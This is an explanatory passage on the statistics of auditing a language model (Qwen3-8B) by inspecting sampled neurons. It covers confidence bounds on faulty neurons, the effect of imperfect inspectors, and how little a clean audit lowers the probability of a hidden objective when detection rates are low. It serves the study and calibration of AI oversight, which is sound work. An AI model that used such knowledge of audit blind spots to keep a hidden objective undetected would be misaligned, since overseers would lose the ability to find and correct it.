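Suppose an auditor inspects 300 randomly chosen neurons in Qwen3-8B and finds no fault in any of them. If a fraction p of the model's neurons are faulty, and the inspector always recognises a faulty neuron, the probability of this result is

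(1 − p)^300.

If about 1 percent of the model's neurons were faulty, the sample would have a 5 percent chance of containing none of them. A higher share would make that chance smaller, so about 1 percent is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. More than 4,000 of the model's 442,368 neurons could therefore still be faulty.

For samples that are small compared with the whole network, the limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of neurons inspected. Ten times as many inspections therefore reduce it about tenfold:

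| Neurons inspected, all without a fault | Hours at one minute each | Upper limit on faulty neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | About 4,400 |
| 3,000 | 50 | About 440 |
| 30,000 | 500 | About 43 |

These limits are useful for common faults but not for rare ones. If ten neurons carry a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 0.7 percent chance of including any of them. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the auditor would have to inspect about 114,500 neurons, or 95 percent of the network if a single neuron carries the fault.

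The sample also has to be random. If the auditor inspects 300 neurons because their labels contain suspicious words, and all of them are harmless, the formula doesn't give a limit for the rest of the network. The search may have used the wrong words, or the labels may have been wrong.

An inspector may also look at a faulty neuron and not recognise the fault. If this happens half the time, the upper limit on the number of faulty neurons, given a clean sample of 300, doubles to about 8,800. If the inspector recognises only one faulty neuron in ten, the limit rises to about 44,000. Inspectors who lack the necessary medical or cultural knowledge might never recognise a particular fault, and a clean sample then sets no limit on how many neurons have it.

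Tests with planted flaws give an idea of how much a clean audit should change an auditor's mind. Let π be the probability of a fault before the audit, and d the probability that the audit finds the fault if it exists. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

If the auditor starts with a 20 percent probability that the model has a hidden objective, a clean result changes it as follows:

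| Probability that the audit finds an existing fault (d) | Probability of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 3% | 19.5% |
| 15% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

The first two rows roughly match the agent's success rates without and with a natural language autoencoder. At those rates, an audit that finds nothing barely changes the probability that the model has a flaw. Such a result is reassuring only if the method finds most planted flaws.

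An auditor can estimate d for a particular audit by planting flaws of the suspected kind in several copies of the model. The auditor then mixes these with unaltered copies and has the inspectors examine them all without knowing which are which. A precise estimate requires many copies. If the inspectors find the flaw in 6 of 10 altered copies, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.
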